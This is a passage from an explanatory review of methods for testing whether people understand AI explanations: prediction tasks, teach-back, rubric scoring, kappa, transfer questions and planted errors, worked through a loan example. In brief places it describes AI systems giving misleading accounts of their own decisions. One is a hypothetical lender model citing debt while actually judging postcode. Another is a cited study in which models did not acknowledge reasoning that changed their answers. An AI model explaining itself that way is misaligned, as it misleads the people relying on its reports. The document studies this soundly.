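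The reason may be that two questions about one passage can depend on the same sentence, so reasoning about one can help answer the other. Hong and Roth checked this by giving the judge one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama and an average of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models. About three quarters of the gain therefore wasn't specific to Llama. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would also do better with whole sentences than with highlighted words.

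### Newer models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. To allow for high starting scores, the researchers divided the usual gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

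An explanation that raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 80% closes a third of the gap to perfect prediction. Every model's explanations helped, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap. The share was largest for predictions about diabetes (43%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6%).

For the ten models listed, between 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the follow-up wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

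Some apparent failures occur because models don't answer consistently. For one open model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would close only 78% of the gap.

These results are more encouraging than the students', but the two studies differ in their questions, the models they explained and who made the predictions. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, did use human annotators, and extended the test from yes-or-no answers to news summaries and medical suggestions. They broke each explanation into small claims and asked people what each claim implied for other texts. They suggest that the test suits skill-based tasks, such as summarising, better than knowledge-based ones.

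### Useful or true?

An explanation can help people predict a model even if it misstates how the model reached its answer. Suppose a lender uses a language model that refuses applicants from certain postcodes but explains every refusal by high debts. If people in those postcodes usually do have high debts, someone who believes the explanation can still predict most decisions. The tester would discover that the explanation is false only by including applicants who have low debts but live in a refused postcode, or who have high debts but live in an accepted one.

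A true account can also be useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's raw numerical weights, which describe it exactly but which nobody can read.

Mayne and colleagues combine the two claims by treating an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. By that standard, the postcode explanation would look fairly faithful on any set of applicants whose debts and postcodes are correlated. They get better evidence of whether an account is true by swapping explanations. Explanations written by another model that had given the same answer closed slightly less of the gap than the model's own, for example 31.7% instead of 35.9% for the GPT-5 family. The difference was about 2 to 4 percentage points for all five families. Models therefore seem to put some information into their explanations that other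 models can't supply, but most of the benefit comes from reasons that either could have given.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested more directly whether written reasoning affects answers. Researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning before the models answered, such as a reason to avoid naming Einstein. The insertions reliably changed the answers across 45,000 samples from three models, so written reasoning can help produce an answer. But the models didn't acknowledge the influence when asked, so their later accounts of themselves left out a real cause.

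Even if the written reasoning is part of how a model reaches its answer, a reader may misjudge which parts mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests this with 50 multiple-choice questions. People see a model's reasoning up to some step, with four earlier steps highlighted, and choose the one whose removal would have changed that step. The answer key comes from the model's behaviour, so a person who picks the step that makes the most sensible story can still be wrong.

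## Can the person explain it back?

A prediction is easy to mark but doesn't show the reasoning behind it. If A predicts that the model will refuse a neighbour, A may have compared the neighbour's spare money with the 1,000 euros, or may just think the neighbour is bad with money. An explain-back shows the tester more of the person's reasoning, but it is harder to mark.

### From Pask to the clinic

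The cyberneticist Gordon Pask made restating what one has learned central to conversation theory, an account of learning he developed in the 1970s with Bernard Scott and others. Pask treated learning as a conversation in which two people try to reach the same understanding of a topic. They may wrongly think they agree, so a learner's nod is weak evidence of understanding. In what Pask called teachback, the learner teaches the topic to someone else, which reveals any difference in understanding.

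Pask distinguished knowing how to do a topic from explaining what it means in terms of other topics. Learners could show they knew how by building a working model instead of talking. Similarly, A could change the figures in a loan calculator until the shortfall disappeared, and would then have to explain why lower debt payments remove it.

In medicine, clinicians check understanding with teach-back. They explain something, such as how to take a medicine, and ask the patient to restate it. If the patient leaves something out or gets it wrong, the clinician explains again and asks again. For practical skills, clinicians use "show-back", in which the patient demonstrates the skill. Doctors can overestimate what their patients know. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could correctly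 recall it.

The procedure varies because there is no standard definition. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends opening with a statement that focuses on how well the surgeon and patient are communicating, which may keep patients from feeling tested.

### Better care is not evidence of a good test

In *Closing the loop* (2003), Dean Schillinger and co-authors analysed recordings of visits between 38 physicians and 74 patients who had diabetes and low health literacy. The physicians checked recall or comprehension of 15 of 124 new concepts, and did so in 12 of 61 visits. Patients whose physicians checked were more likely to have long-term blood sugar at or below the group's average. After adjustment for other factors, their odds were 15 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 111.

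This was an observational study, so the checking may not have caused the difference. Physicians may find more time to check when a patient's diabetes is already under control. The study also didn't isolate the effect of restating. According to UCSF's *Simple Communication Technique Could Help Diabetes Patients* (2003), some physicians asked patients to restate the instructions, while others only asked them to respond to new information. The university also reported that checking did not make visits longer.

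Randomised trials give better evidence about care. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine, with 1,299 participants. The most consistent benefit was that caregivers gave children safer doses of medicine, and the reviewers rated the evidence for this as moderate-certainty. But most trials combined teach-back with other help, such as pictograms, plain language or dosing tools. In one trial that came closer to isolating teach-back, all 85 caregivers received counselling with visual aids about how much fluoride toothpaste to use, and 43 of them also did a teach-back. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far they strayed from the recommended amount.

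The evidence for adults is also mixed. Şenol and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis that found no consistent effect on knowledge, although people felt more capable and followed health advice better. *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back* tested the method on a telephone health service and found no overall effect on secondary outcomes such as callers' confidence, but some weak signs that it helped callers with low health literacy.

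These trials tested teach-back as a treatment and measured its effect another way, for example by watching a parent measure a dose. Teach-back could prevent dosing errors even if nurses were bad at predicting from parents' restatements who would make them, because hearing the instructions twice might help every parent. To validate the restatement as a test, researchers would have to score it, have the parent measure a dose before anyone corrects mistakes in the restatement, and check whether parents with low scores make more dosing errors. They could still correct any misunderstanding before the family goes home.

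Şenol and colleagues describe teach-back as a way to evaluate how clearly the clinician communicated, rather than the caregiver's knowledge or memory. On this view, a poor restatement suggests that the explanation was unclear. *Promoting patient comprehension of relevant health information* proposes a version for research, in which patients explain their diagnosis and treatment plan as fully as they can and researchers compare their answers with the actual diagnosis and plan.

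### Scoring two answers to the lender's letter

The tester should write a scoring guide, or rubric, for that comparison before reading any answers. In *Speak Fast, Use Jargon, and Don't Repeat Yourself*, a trial of videos for emergency patients, researchers asked three questions about each patient's discharge instructions. They decided beforehand which partial answers would earn half a point, so they couldn't adjust the standard to suit the answers.

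Suppose the lender asks two customers in A's position to explain the refusal.

- Copied answer: "The lender refused me because I have 800 euros left each month and it requires 1,000."
- Reworked answer: "My debts leave me 200 euros a month short of what the lender wants. If I had been paying 200 less, I would have had enough."

| Item in the rubric | Copied answer | Reworked answer |
|---|---|---|
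| Idea: the refusal concerns the money left each month | 1 | 1 |
| Idea: the lender requires a minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Idea: the applicant is below the minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Link: lower debt payments leave more money | 0 | 1 |
| Link: enough of a reduction would remove the shortfall | 0 | 1 |
| Errors added (minus 1 each) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

Both customers would get full marks on a rubric with only the three ideas. Scoring the links between ideas would distinguish the two customers, because the effect of lower debt payments isn't in the letter. But the copied answer doesn't prove a lack of understanding. The customer who wrote it may know what would have changed the decision and not have thought to mention it, so the tester should ask.

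To mark errors, a tester has to decide whether to check the customer's answer against the letter or against the model. If a customer adds that anyone with 1,000 euros left gets a loan, a tester checking against the letter might mark the claim as unsupported, while one checking against the model has to mark it as wrong because of the condition about missed payments. It also helps to report errors separately from the total. If errors are subtracted from points, a customer with five points and two errors gets the same score as one with three points and no errors, but the first needs correcting and the second needs to hear more.

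### Do two raters agree?

Raters can disagree about whether "200 euros short" expresses the idea of a minimum. Two people therefore usually score some of the same answers independently. The share of answers on which they agree can be misleading, because two raters who both tick nearly every box will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

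A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters read 50 answers and note whether each contains a certain idea. The table shows one idea that nearly everyone mentions and another that about half mention.

| | Idea in most answers | Idea in half the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters find it | 40 | 21 |
| Neither finds it | 2 | 21 |
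| Only rater 1 finds it | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater 2 finds it | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 79% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.68 |

For the common idea, each rater ticks 44 of the 50 answers, or 88%. If they ticked that many at random, both would tick the same answer 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and both would leave it blank 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12). They would therefore agree 78.9% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789), or 0.24. The raters disagree about eight answers in both columns, but they show much ability to tell the answers apart only in the right-hand one.

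In the emergency department trial, two researchers used unweighted kappa to check how well their scores agreed for 30 patients. Unweighted kappa counts a disagreement between no points and one point the same as a disagreement between half a point and one point.

### What people said about songs and a game

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) used people's free answers to score their mental models, or internal pictures of how a system works. The researchers played each of 17 participants up to eight songs chosen for them by a recommender. It found listeners with similar tastes, took artists from their collections, and used 100 decision trees to pick songs. Participants had explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it. They completed a questionnaire at the end.

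Each person's score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The explanations differed in how truthfully they described the system and how much of it they covered. The group with the most truthful and complete version had three of the four highest scores, and nobody outside it correctly described how the system selected songs. Each group had only about four people, so this result is tentative. Some people in the other groups had seen a simplified account in which one feature decided everything, and they could have understood that account perfectly without being able to describe the real process.

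Subtracting errors stops people from scoring well by saying everything that comes to mind. But the method still favours people who say more, because anyone who is right more often than wrong can raise their score by continuing. Someone who makes three correct statements and stops gets the same score as someone who makes eight correct and five incorrect ones.

Two researchers coded 12% of the data and agreed on 83%, then one of them coded the rest. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes both raters applied by the number either applied. For the common idea in the table above, the index would also be 83% (40 ÷ 48), even though kappa is only 0.24. Kulesza and colleagues' coding was probably better than that comparison suggests, since raters with many codes to choose from rarely pick the same one by chance, but a reader can't confirm this from the index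 alone.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, scored participants' explanations against fixed criteria, which limited how much they could gain by saying more. The 124 participants, none of them computer science students, watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game. The agent had learned by trial and error which attacks earned points. At the end, participants described its approach in their own words. Each of four basic concepts, such as that the agent tried to maximise its score, was worth 25% of the mark. Finer points earned small bonuses and errors led to small deductions. Changing the size of these bonuses and deductions made little difference to the comparisons between groups.

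People who saw both heatmaps of what the agent attended to and bars showing the rewards it expected scored significantly higher than people who saw neither. In their free answers, eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, pointed out a kind of bug in the agent, which had an exaggerated expectation of being penalised for harming its allies. With a fixed set of questions, this could easily have been missed.

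Newer studies have combined free answers with other tests or used other tests instead. Baer and colleagues asked open questions after a prediction test, which let them find people who predicted accurately but named the wrong rule. Xuan and colleagues used fixed questions instead, including which single factor an applicant could change to get a score of 50. Fixed questions are quicker to mark and don't favor articulate people, but they also provide hints, since this one prompts a customer to think about changing one factor when they would never have thought of it themselves.

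### Language models as graders

Reading hundreds of free answers is slow, so researchers have reason to want a language model to do it. Recent studies of AI explanations have used models for the related job of scoring the explanations people receive. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), two language models compared generated descriptions of AI charts with descriptions from experts. The study then measured how well people felt they understood, so neither step tested comprehension.

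*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) used three models to judge explanations of a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. The judges had handwritten answers for reference, gave reasons for their scores and marked down overly technical language. One judge, o3-mini, had written none of the explanations, which the researchers thought would help keep the judging neutral. The researchers also ran a trial with people and concluded that model-written explanations are not yet good enough to teach people the strategy. Even when a model approves of an explanation, it is therefore still necessary to test what people learned from it.

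Customers write fragments, misspell words and leave steps out, and a model grading their answers may fill in a missing step from its own knowledge and give credit for it. The copied answer about the loan is especially risky because every word of it is correct. Before relying on a model, a tester should have two people score a sample and calculate the model's kappa with each of them. If both kappas are about as high as the kappa between the two people, the model agrees with them about as consistently as they agree with each other. The sample should include copied answers and fluent wrong ones, because a model could do well on ordinary answers and still fail on these.

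### Reciting without understanding

The oldest problem with asking people to explain something back is that they can parrot it. Asking them to use their own words helps less than it seems to, because they can swap in synonyms without thinking about the content. A customer who writes "I keep 800 a month and they want 1,000" has changed most of the letter's words without adding any information.

Taking the letter away prevents copying but also tests memory. It is better to ask for something the letter doesn't contain, such as what would have removed the shortfall, or how to explain the refusal to a friend who has a higher income and higher debts. If a customer answers that lower debt payments would help, the tester can also ask whether 150 euros less would be enough.

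### Understanding without the words

Someone who understood may still give a poor answer because of limited verbal skill. Testers can accept speech or drawings, mark content and ignore style, and prompt everyone once with the same neutral question, such as "Is there anything else?" They can also have people explain something familiar, such as how to make tea, and use those scores to estimate how much of the variation in people's answers comes from general skill at explaining.

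Other people can use what they know but can't state it, however well they write. More time or a better prompt won't help them. They need a task that lets them show what they know, as in Pask's working models and the clinician's show-back. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) see promise in combining prediction tasks with interviews afterwards. A customer who predicts well but explains badly may know the rule without being able to state it, or may be following a wrong rule that happened to fit the test cases. The tester can find out which by adding cases where the two rules give different decisions.

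### Answers written by a chatbot

People who take a test online can paste the letter into a chatbot and submit the result. The chatbot would probably produce something like the reworked answer, with both links and no errors, so neither a better rubric nor a ban on copied wording protects against this. If a language model grades the answers, it may favour text that resembles its own.

The most direct remedy is to supervise people while they answer. Kulesza and colleagues asked their questions in person, and Anderson and colleagues asked theirs in a laboratory. Online, a tester can ask for a spoken answer, or ask a follow-up question about the person's own answer and allow little time to reply. But time pressure and spoken answers are hardest on people who already struggle to put things into words. Blocking the paste function stops only people who won't bother to retype a chatbot's answer.

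### The test teaches

Explaining something can also improve a person's understanding of it. In a 1994 experiment by Michelene Chi and co-authors, 14 eighth-grade students explained each line of a text about the human circulatory system to themselves, while ten others read the text twice. Both groups took a test before and after reading, and the students who explained improved more. Among them, those who gave many explanations understood the system better than those who gave few, although more capable students may have more to explain.

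An explain-back can therefore change the understanding it is supposed to measure. This is welcome in medicine, but it is a problem for a lender comparing two versions of its letter. Customers who work hard at restating the worse letter may figure out what it failed to make clear, which shrinks the measured difference in understanding between the two versions.

Studies can lead participants to explain a system even when they never set out to use an explain-back. Mueller and colleagues warn that experimental procedures tacitly make participants explain things to themselves. Anderson and colleagues asked participants at each of 14 points in a game what the agent would attack and why. Even participants who had seen no explanations had therefore practised explaining the agent 14 times before they wrote the final description.

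An explain-back also affects any later test in the same session. Suppose customers predict 70% of the model's decisions correctly after an explain-back, while others who skip it get 62%. A researcher who tested only the first group would credit the letter with eight percentage points that came from the writing. If the predictions come first, the new cases show customers which facts vary, which may improve what they write. The tester can assign the order at random and compare the letters using only the first test each person took, though this leaves half as many scores for each test. The order also matters for ratings of understanding, since some people in the loan experiment lowered theirs after writing an explanation.

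## Can the person go beyond what the explanation said?

A customer who explains a letter back well may have understood it or may just have a good memory. The psychologist Walter Kintsch built a theory of reading around this difference. A reader's textbase holds what the text states, while the situation model represents what the text describes, using both the text and what the reader already knows. His 1994 example is a short passage about babies with a hole in the wall that divides the heart. The passage says that their blood can't get rid of enough carbon dioxide through the lungs and therefore looks purple. A reader can repeat this without knowing what the hole has to do with the lungs. Someone who knows how blood circulates can work out that some blood crosses through the hole and misses the lungs, even though the passage doesn't say so.

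An explanation that is easier to remember can produce a weaker situation model. In 1996 Danielle McNamara, Kintsch and co-authors gave students versions of a text about heart disease that either spelled out how the ideas were connected or left gaps. Students who knew little about the heart did better with the fuller text. Students who knew more also remembered the fuller text better, but solved problems better after reading the one with gaps, presumably because they had to fill the gaps themselves. A lender that compared two letters only by what customers remembered could therefore choose the wrong letter for its better-informed customers.

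The educational psychologist Richard Mayer turned a similar distinction into a pair of tests. After a lesson on how lightning forms, people take a retention test, in which they write down everything they remember. They also take a transfer test, in which they answer questions that the lesson didn't, such as how to make lightning less intense or why there might be clouds without lightning. Scorers count the acceptable answers. Mayer treats good retention with poor transfer as a sign of rote learning, and good results on both as a sign that the person made sense of the lesson.

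### Near and far transfer

Transfer is near when the new problem closely resembles the one in the explanation, and far when it looks different but has the same solution. Researchers have no agreed scale for this distance, partly because problems can differ in several ways at once. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci listed six in 2002, including the subject, the place and the time that has passed. After an explanation about one loan, a question about another loan is near in subject, but it is far in time if the lender asks it a year later.

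The lender could ask A these three questions without letting A look at the letter.

| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How much does the lender require applicants to have left each month? | 1,000 euros |
| Near transfer | A gets a raise of 300 euros a month and takes on a car loan that costs 150 a month. Would A now reach the minimum? | No, because A would have 950 euros left |
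| Far transfer | A charity has to give a new project to one of two clinics. Clinic X has 60 nurses, 55 of them with full schedules. Clinic Y has 20 nurses, 8 of them with full schedules. Which clinic would the charity choose if it judged clinics the way the lender judges applicants? | Clinic Y, which has 12 nurses to spare, while X has only 5 |

To answer the far-transfer question, A has to see that the lender looks at what remains after existing commitments, not at the total. The wording also includes an instruction to use the letter. Without that hint, A would also have to notice the similarity, which people are surprisingly bad at.

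Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak demonstrated the problem in 1980 with a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about one person in ten finds it unaided. Before giving students the puzzle, Gick and Holyoak had them read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Small groups can pass safely along the roads to it, but a large force would set off mines. The general divides his army and sends each group down a different road so that they all arrive together.

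In one experiment, students studied this story and two unrelated ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then tried to solve the tumour puzzle. Only 20% found the solution with converging rays on their own, compared with 92% when the experimenters suggested that one of the stories might help. A tester who saw only the lower figure might conclude that most students hadn't understood the story, when most only needed to be told it was relevant. A tester can distinguish failing to understand an explanation from failing to notice that it applies by asking the question without a hint, asking again with one, and recording both answers.

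### Knowing what the letter leaves open

Going beyond an explanation can also be a mistake. Suppose the lender asks A whether the model would approve someone who has 1,050 euros left. In a simulation test, "approve" is right if the applicant has missed no payment. But if the tester is checking whether A recognises the letter's limits, the right answer is "I can't tell", because the letter doesn't say that 1,000 euros is enough.

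Xuan and colleagues tested this by quizzing 200 British participants on models that predict the risk of chronic disease. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, a bar chart of how much the model relied on each factor settled whether blood glucose was the most important. It left open whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show whether a factor raised or lowered it. Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and patient, so that knowledge from one wouldn't help with the next.

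The table shows how many people answered correctly. The study reports the 39% directly, but the other figures in the last column are estimates from its regression results.

| Explanation | Statement it settled | Statement it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of how the prediction changes with two factors | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of each factor's overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change that would reverse the prediction | 53% | 39% |
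| The full model, as a tree or a formula | 50% | about 27% |

People were least likely to recognise the limits of the two explanations they read best. Those who did well on statements the explanation settled did no better than others on statements it left open, so a high score on an ordinary comprehension quiz is weak evidence that someone won't read too much into an explanation.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On the settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, but on the open statements, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident. The difference was statistically significant for the importance chart and the full model, but not for the other two explanations.

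This could partly reflect the answer options, since people may choose "cannot infer" just because they feel unsure. But Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident quarter of participants chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times in eight statements, compared with 1.88). It was the right answer for four of the eight, so people at all levels of confidence chose it too rarely. Background knowledge may be another reason. Most people have heard that being overweight is bad for health, and may have judged the statement about body mass index by that instead of by the chart.

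Instead of offering a "cannot infer" option, a tester can ask what else A would want to know before telling the sister she will get the loan. A person who answers "whether the lender looks at anything besides spare money" has found the gap without a hint. These answers take longer to mark, and a cautious person may ask for more information out of habit.

### Scores after the AI is gone

If an AI is meant to teach a subject, the tester can take the AI away and give the person new problems to solve. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two pictured meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. For each of eight facts, people answered one question before any help, one with help and one afterwards without help, always about different meals. Researchers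 have also used this sequence with chess grandmasters who studied the play of the AI system AlphaZero.

The help came from a simulated AI that was always right, and the form of the help differed across three experiments. In every experiment, participants also answered some questions without the AI. After some of these they learned only whether they were right, and after others they also got a short explanation. Gajos and Mamykina measured progress much as Mayne and colleagues did, by dividing each improvement by the largest improvement possible. If the later score was lower than the first, they divided the drop by the first score instead. The table gives the average changes from the first questions.

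| Help from the AI | While the AI helped | Afterwards, alone | Afterwards, for facts with right-or-wrong feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

While the AI was helping, all three designs improved people's answers by similar amounts. Once it was gone, only people who had received an explanation without a recommendation did clearly better on facts the AI had explained than on facts it hadn't. A second sample gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina think people had to work with the explanation when it didn't come with an answer. They also mention that the screen layout may have contributed, because the arrows pointed to the explanation in this design and to the recommended meal in the others.

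The last column shows why a comparison is necessary. A researcher who had tested only the recommendation with an explanation might have called the gain of 0.21 learning, but people gained 0.19 without any explanation. Some of that gain may even come from the formula. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, answers two questions before and two after, and learns nothing. Their average change would be about 0.08, because the formula gives a drop from a high score less weight than a rise to it. This affects every condition, so the comparison remains fair.

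*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) used three tasks in a row, with AI help only in the middle one. People did better with help, but they did no better in the last task than in the first. The AI's predictions alone helped them as much as predictions with explanations.

Learners who had help can even score lower than people who had none. Hamsa Bastani and co-authors published a field experiment in 2025 in which Turkish high school students practised mathematics and then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who practised with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students without it, but scored 17% lower on the test. Another group, whose version gave hints instead of answers, solved 127% more practice problems, and the researchers found that this design largely prevented the loss on the test.

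For every ten practice problems solved by a student without a chatbot, a student with the ordinary version solved about 15 and a student with the tutoring version about 23. Although the ordinary chatbot improved practice results, its users scored lower on the test than students who had no chatbot. The test doesn't show why. Students may have misunderstood the chatbot's explanations, or copied its answers without reading the explanations. Bastani and co-authors suspect that students used it as a crutch, which would make the low scores poor evidence about the quality of the explanations. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, so the size of the effect may not apply to current systems, but the concern remains. The think tank FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. The paper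 has not yet been peer reviewed.

### Learning from a false explanation

An unaided test can also show what people learn from an incorrect explanation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (*Don't Be Fooled*, 2025) asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then 12 with or without help from GPT-4o, then six new ones alone. The AI's answers were always correct, but for one group the explanations described features of the wrong style. Afterwards, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions against the correct characteristics. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (an intraclass correlation of 0.755, where 1 is perfect agreement).

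The starting scores in the table follow from the final scores and the gains that the study reports.

| Group (40 people each) | Before | During the main task | Afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answers only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answers and correct explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers and incorrect explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

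Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task on their own, but their unaided test only weakly supports this. People who had read incorrect explanations scored about nine points lower than people who had read correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Those who had read incorrect explanations also did better than people who had no AI. The researchers also point to how far scores fell once the AI was gone. But anyone who accepted all the AI's answers would have scored 100% in the main task, so the fall mostly reflects the loss of those answers.

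The descriptions are better evidence of harm. People given incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the AI's answers. They seem to have learned to recognise the buildings from 12 correctly labelled photographs while picking up false reasons for the labels. A test using only new photographs would have missed this. The worse descriptions are not evidence that people misunderstood the explanations, since someone who fully understood a false explanation should describe the style wrongly.

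Both tests are about architecture, so they don't show whether anyone understood how GPT-4o classified the buildings. Baer and colleagues raise a related objection to studies that measure people's accuracy while an AI helps them. They point out that incorrect explanations may change how much people trust the AI instead of what they understand. Testing people without the AI removes that problem, but a test about architecture still doesn't show whether they understood how the AI classified the buildings.

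### How long does it last?

In most of these studies, the final test came within minutes. The paid participants in Gajos and Mamykina's first experiment typically finished all 24 questions in about six minutes, and the architecture study took 15 minutes on average. A, who plans to reapply next year, needs to remember for much longer.

Evidence from delayed tests is scarcer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to test what people retain from checking claims with an AI, cites a 2026 conference paper titled *Dialogues with AI reduce beliefs in misinformation but build no lasting discernment skills*. A researcher can test whether people still reject a false claim they discussed with the AI by asking about it again, but to test for lasting discernment skills, the researcher has to wait and then use claims those people have never seen.

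A delay also creates problems. People drop out, and those who found the explanation confusing may be the least likely to return. Others learn from different sources in the meantime, as A would by applying to a second lender, so the comparison group has to wait just as long before its test.

### Failing with understanding, passing without it

Someone who understood an explanation can still fail a transfer problem because they lack other knowledge it requires. If the lender's question involved a variable-rate loan, A might know that higher payments leave less money but not that a rise in interest rates increases the payments. The tester can supply that fact in the question, or first check whether A knows it. The less obviously a question relates to the letter, the more the answer also depends on noticing the connection, which Gick and Holyoak's students found difficult.

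People can also solve a transfer problem using what they already knew. Many would choose the clinic with more free nurses without reading any letter. If the question added that the project needs ten nurses, anyone who can subtract could answer it correctly.

A pre-test shows what people could do before they saw the explanation. In the architecture study, people who had seen correct explanations scored seven points higher on the final test than people who had seen only the AI's answers. But they had also scored seven points higher on the pre-test, so both groups improved by almost the same amount. The starting difference was small enough to be chance, so the improvement scores are uncertain too. Each test had only six photographs, so one lucky guess adds 17 points, and subtracting one noisy score from another gives an even noisier result.

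*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) includes the pre-test score as a covariate when comparing groups, instead of subtracting it from the post-test score. Subtraction assumes that a person who starts ten points ahead and learns nothing would finish ten points ahead. A covariate analysis estimates from the data how much of that lead usually remains, which tends to be less when the pre-test is short.

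The drawback of a pre-test is that it gives people practice and tells them what to look for. If the lender asks A about debt payments before sending the letter, A will probably read that part of the letter more carefully. A control group that takes the same tests but doesn't get the explanation accounts for the practice. The tester can also let half of each group skip the pre-test to find out whether it changed how people read the letter.

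Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to get mathematics hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. The two hint groups did not differ significantly from each other, but without the no-hint group, that result could also have meant that neither kind of hint taught anyone anything. The word "equivalent" in the title is somewhat strong, since failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

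A control group shows how much a letter teaches customers on average, but not whether A understood it. To test A's understanding, the lender needs questions on which common sense and the letter lead to different answers. It could describe one applicant who earns 6,000 euros a month and pays 5,200 on debts, and another who earns 1,900 and pays 700, and ask which of them meets the minimum. Someone who assumes that lenders prefer high earners will choose the first, who has only 800 euros left, over the second, who has 1,200.

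## Can the person find a planted error?

A transfer problem shows whether a person can use an explanation. Some explanations are wrong, and someone who understands one should be more likely to notice. A tester can check this by planting an error in an explanation, or in the model behind it, and seeing whether the person finds it. The method comes from reading research in the 1970s, when psychologists studied whether readers notice that a text doesn't make sense.

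### Contradictions on the page

In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, Markman (1979) gave children short essays that contradicted themselves. One essay said that no light reaches the bottom of the ocean, but that some fish there recognise their food by its colour. Children noticed a contradiction more often when the essay stated both halves than when they had to infer one, such as that fish can't see colours in the dark. Even 12-year-olds missed many of the contradictions. Markman concluded that to notice a contradiction, a reader has to remember both statements, draw any inference that connects them, keep them in mind together and compare them. Children from third to sixth grade could do this but didn't unless prompted.

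Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, tested adults in conditions that should have made the errors easy to find. They told 94 psychology students that the texts could contain contradictions, asked them to look for these, and went through two examples with them. The students could see the text throughout. Each student read one sound text and two in which the last sentence contradicted the one before it. To get credit, students had to write down the numbers of both sentences and explain the conflict.

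In a text about politics, the second-to-last sentence reports frequent swings in voters' preferences. In one version, the last sentence gives a reason for "this stability". The word "this" implies that stability was already mentioned, so readers look back for it and find the opposite. In another version, the last sentence ends with "thus stabilizing political opinions", which presents the stability as new information. Glenberg and colleagues expected readers to accept new information without checking it against the earlier text. They also expected readers to miss the contradiction more often when two introductory paragraphs came before the paragraph containing it. The table, calculated from their counts, shows that both predictions were correct.

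| Length of text | How the last sentence presents the conflicting claim | Found the contradiction | Missed it but rated their understanding 3 or 4 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As already mentioned | 89% | 6% |
| One paragraph | As new | 68% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | As already mentioned | 64% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | As new | 38% | 51% |

The ratings did little to show which students had noticed the contradiction. Students gave a 3 or 4 in 80% of the cases where they found it and 68% of the cases where they missed it. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until something signals a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term.

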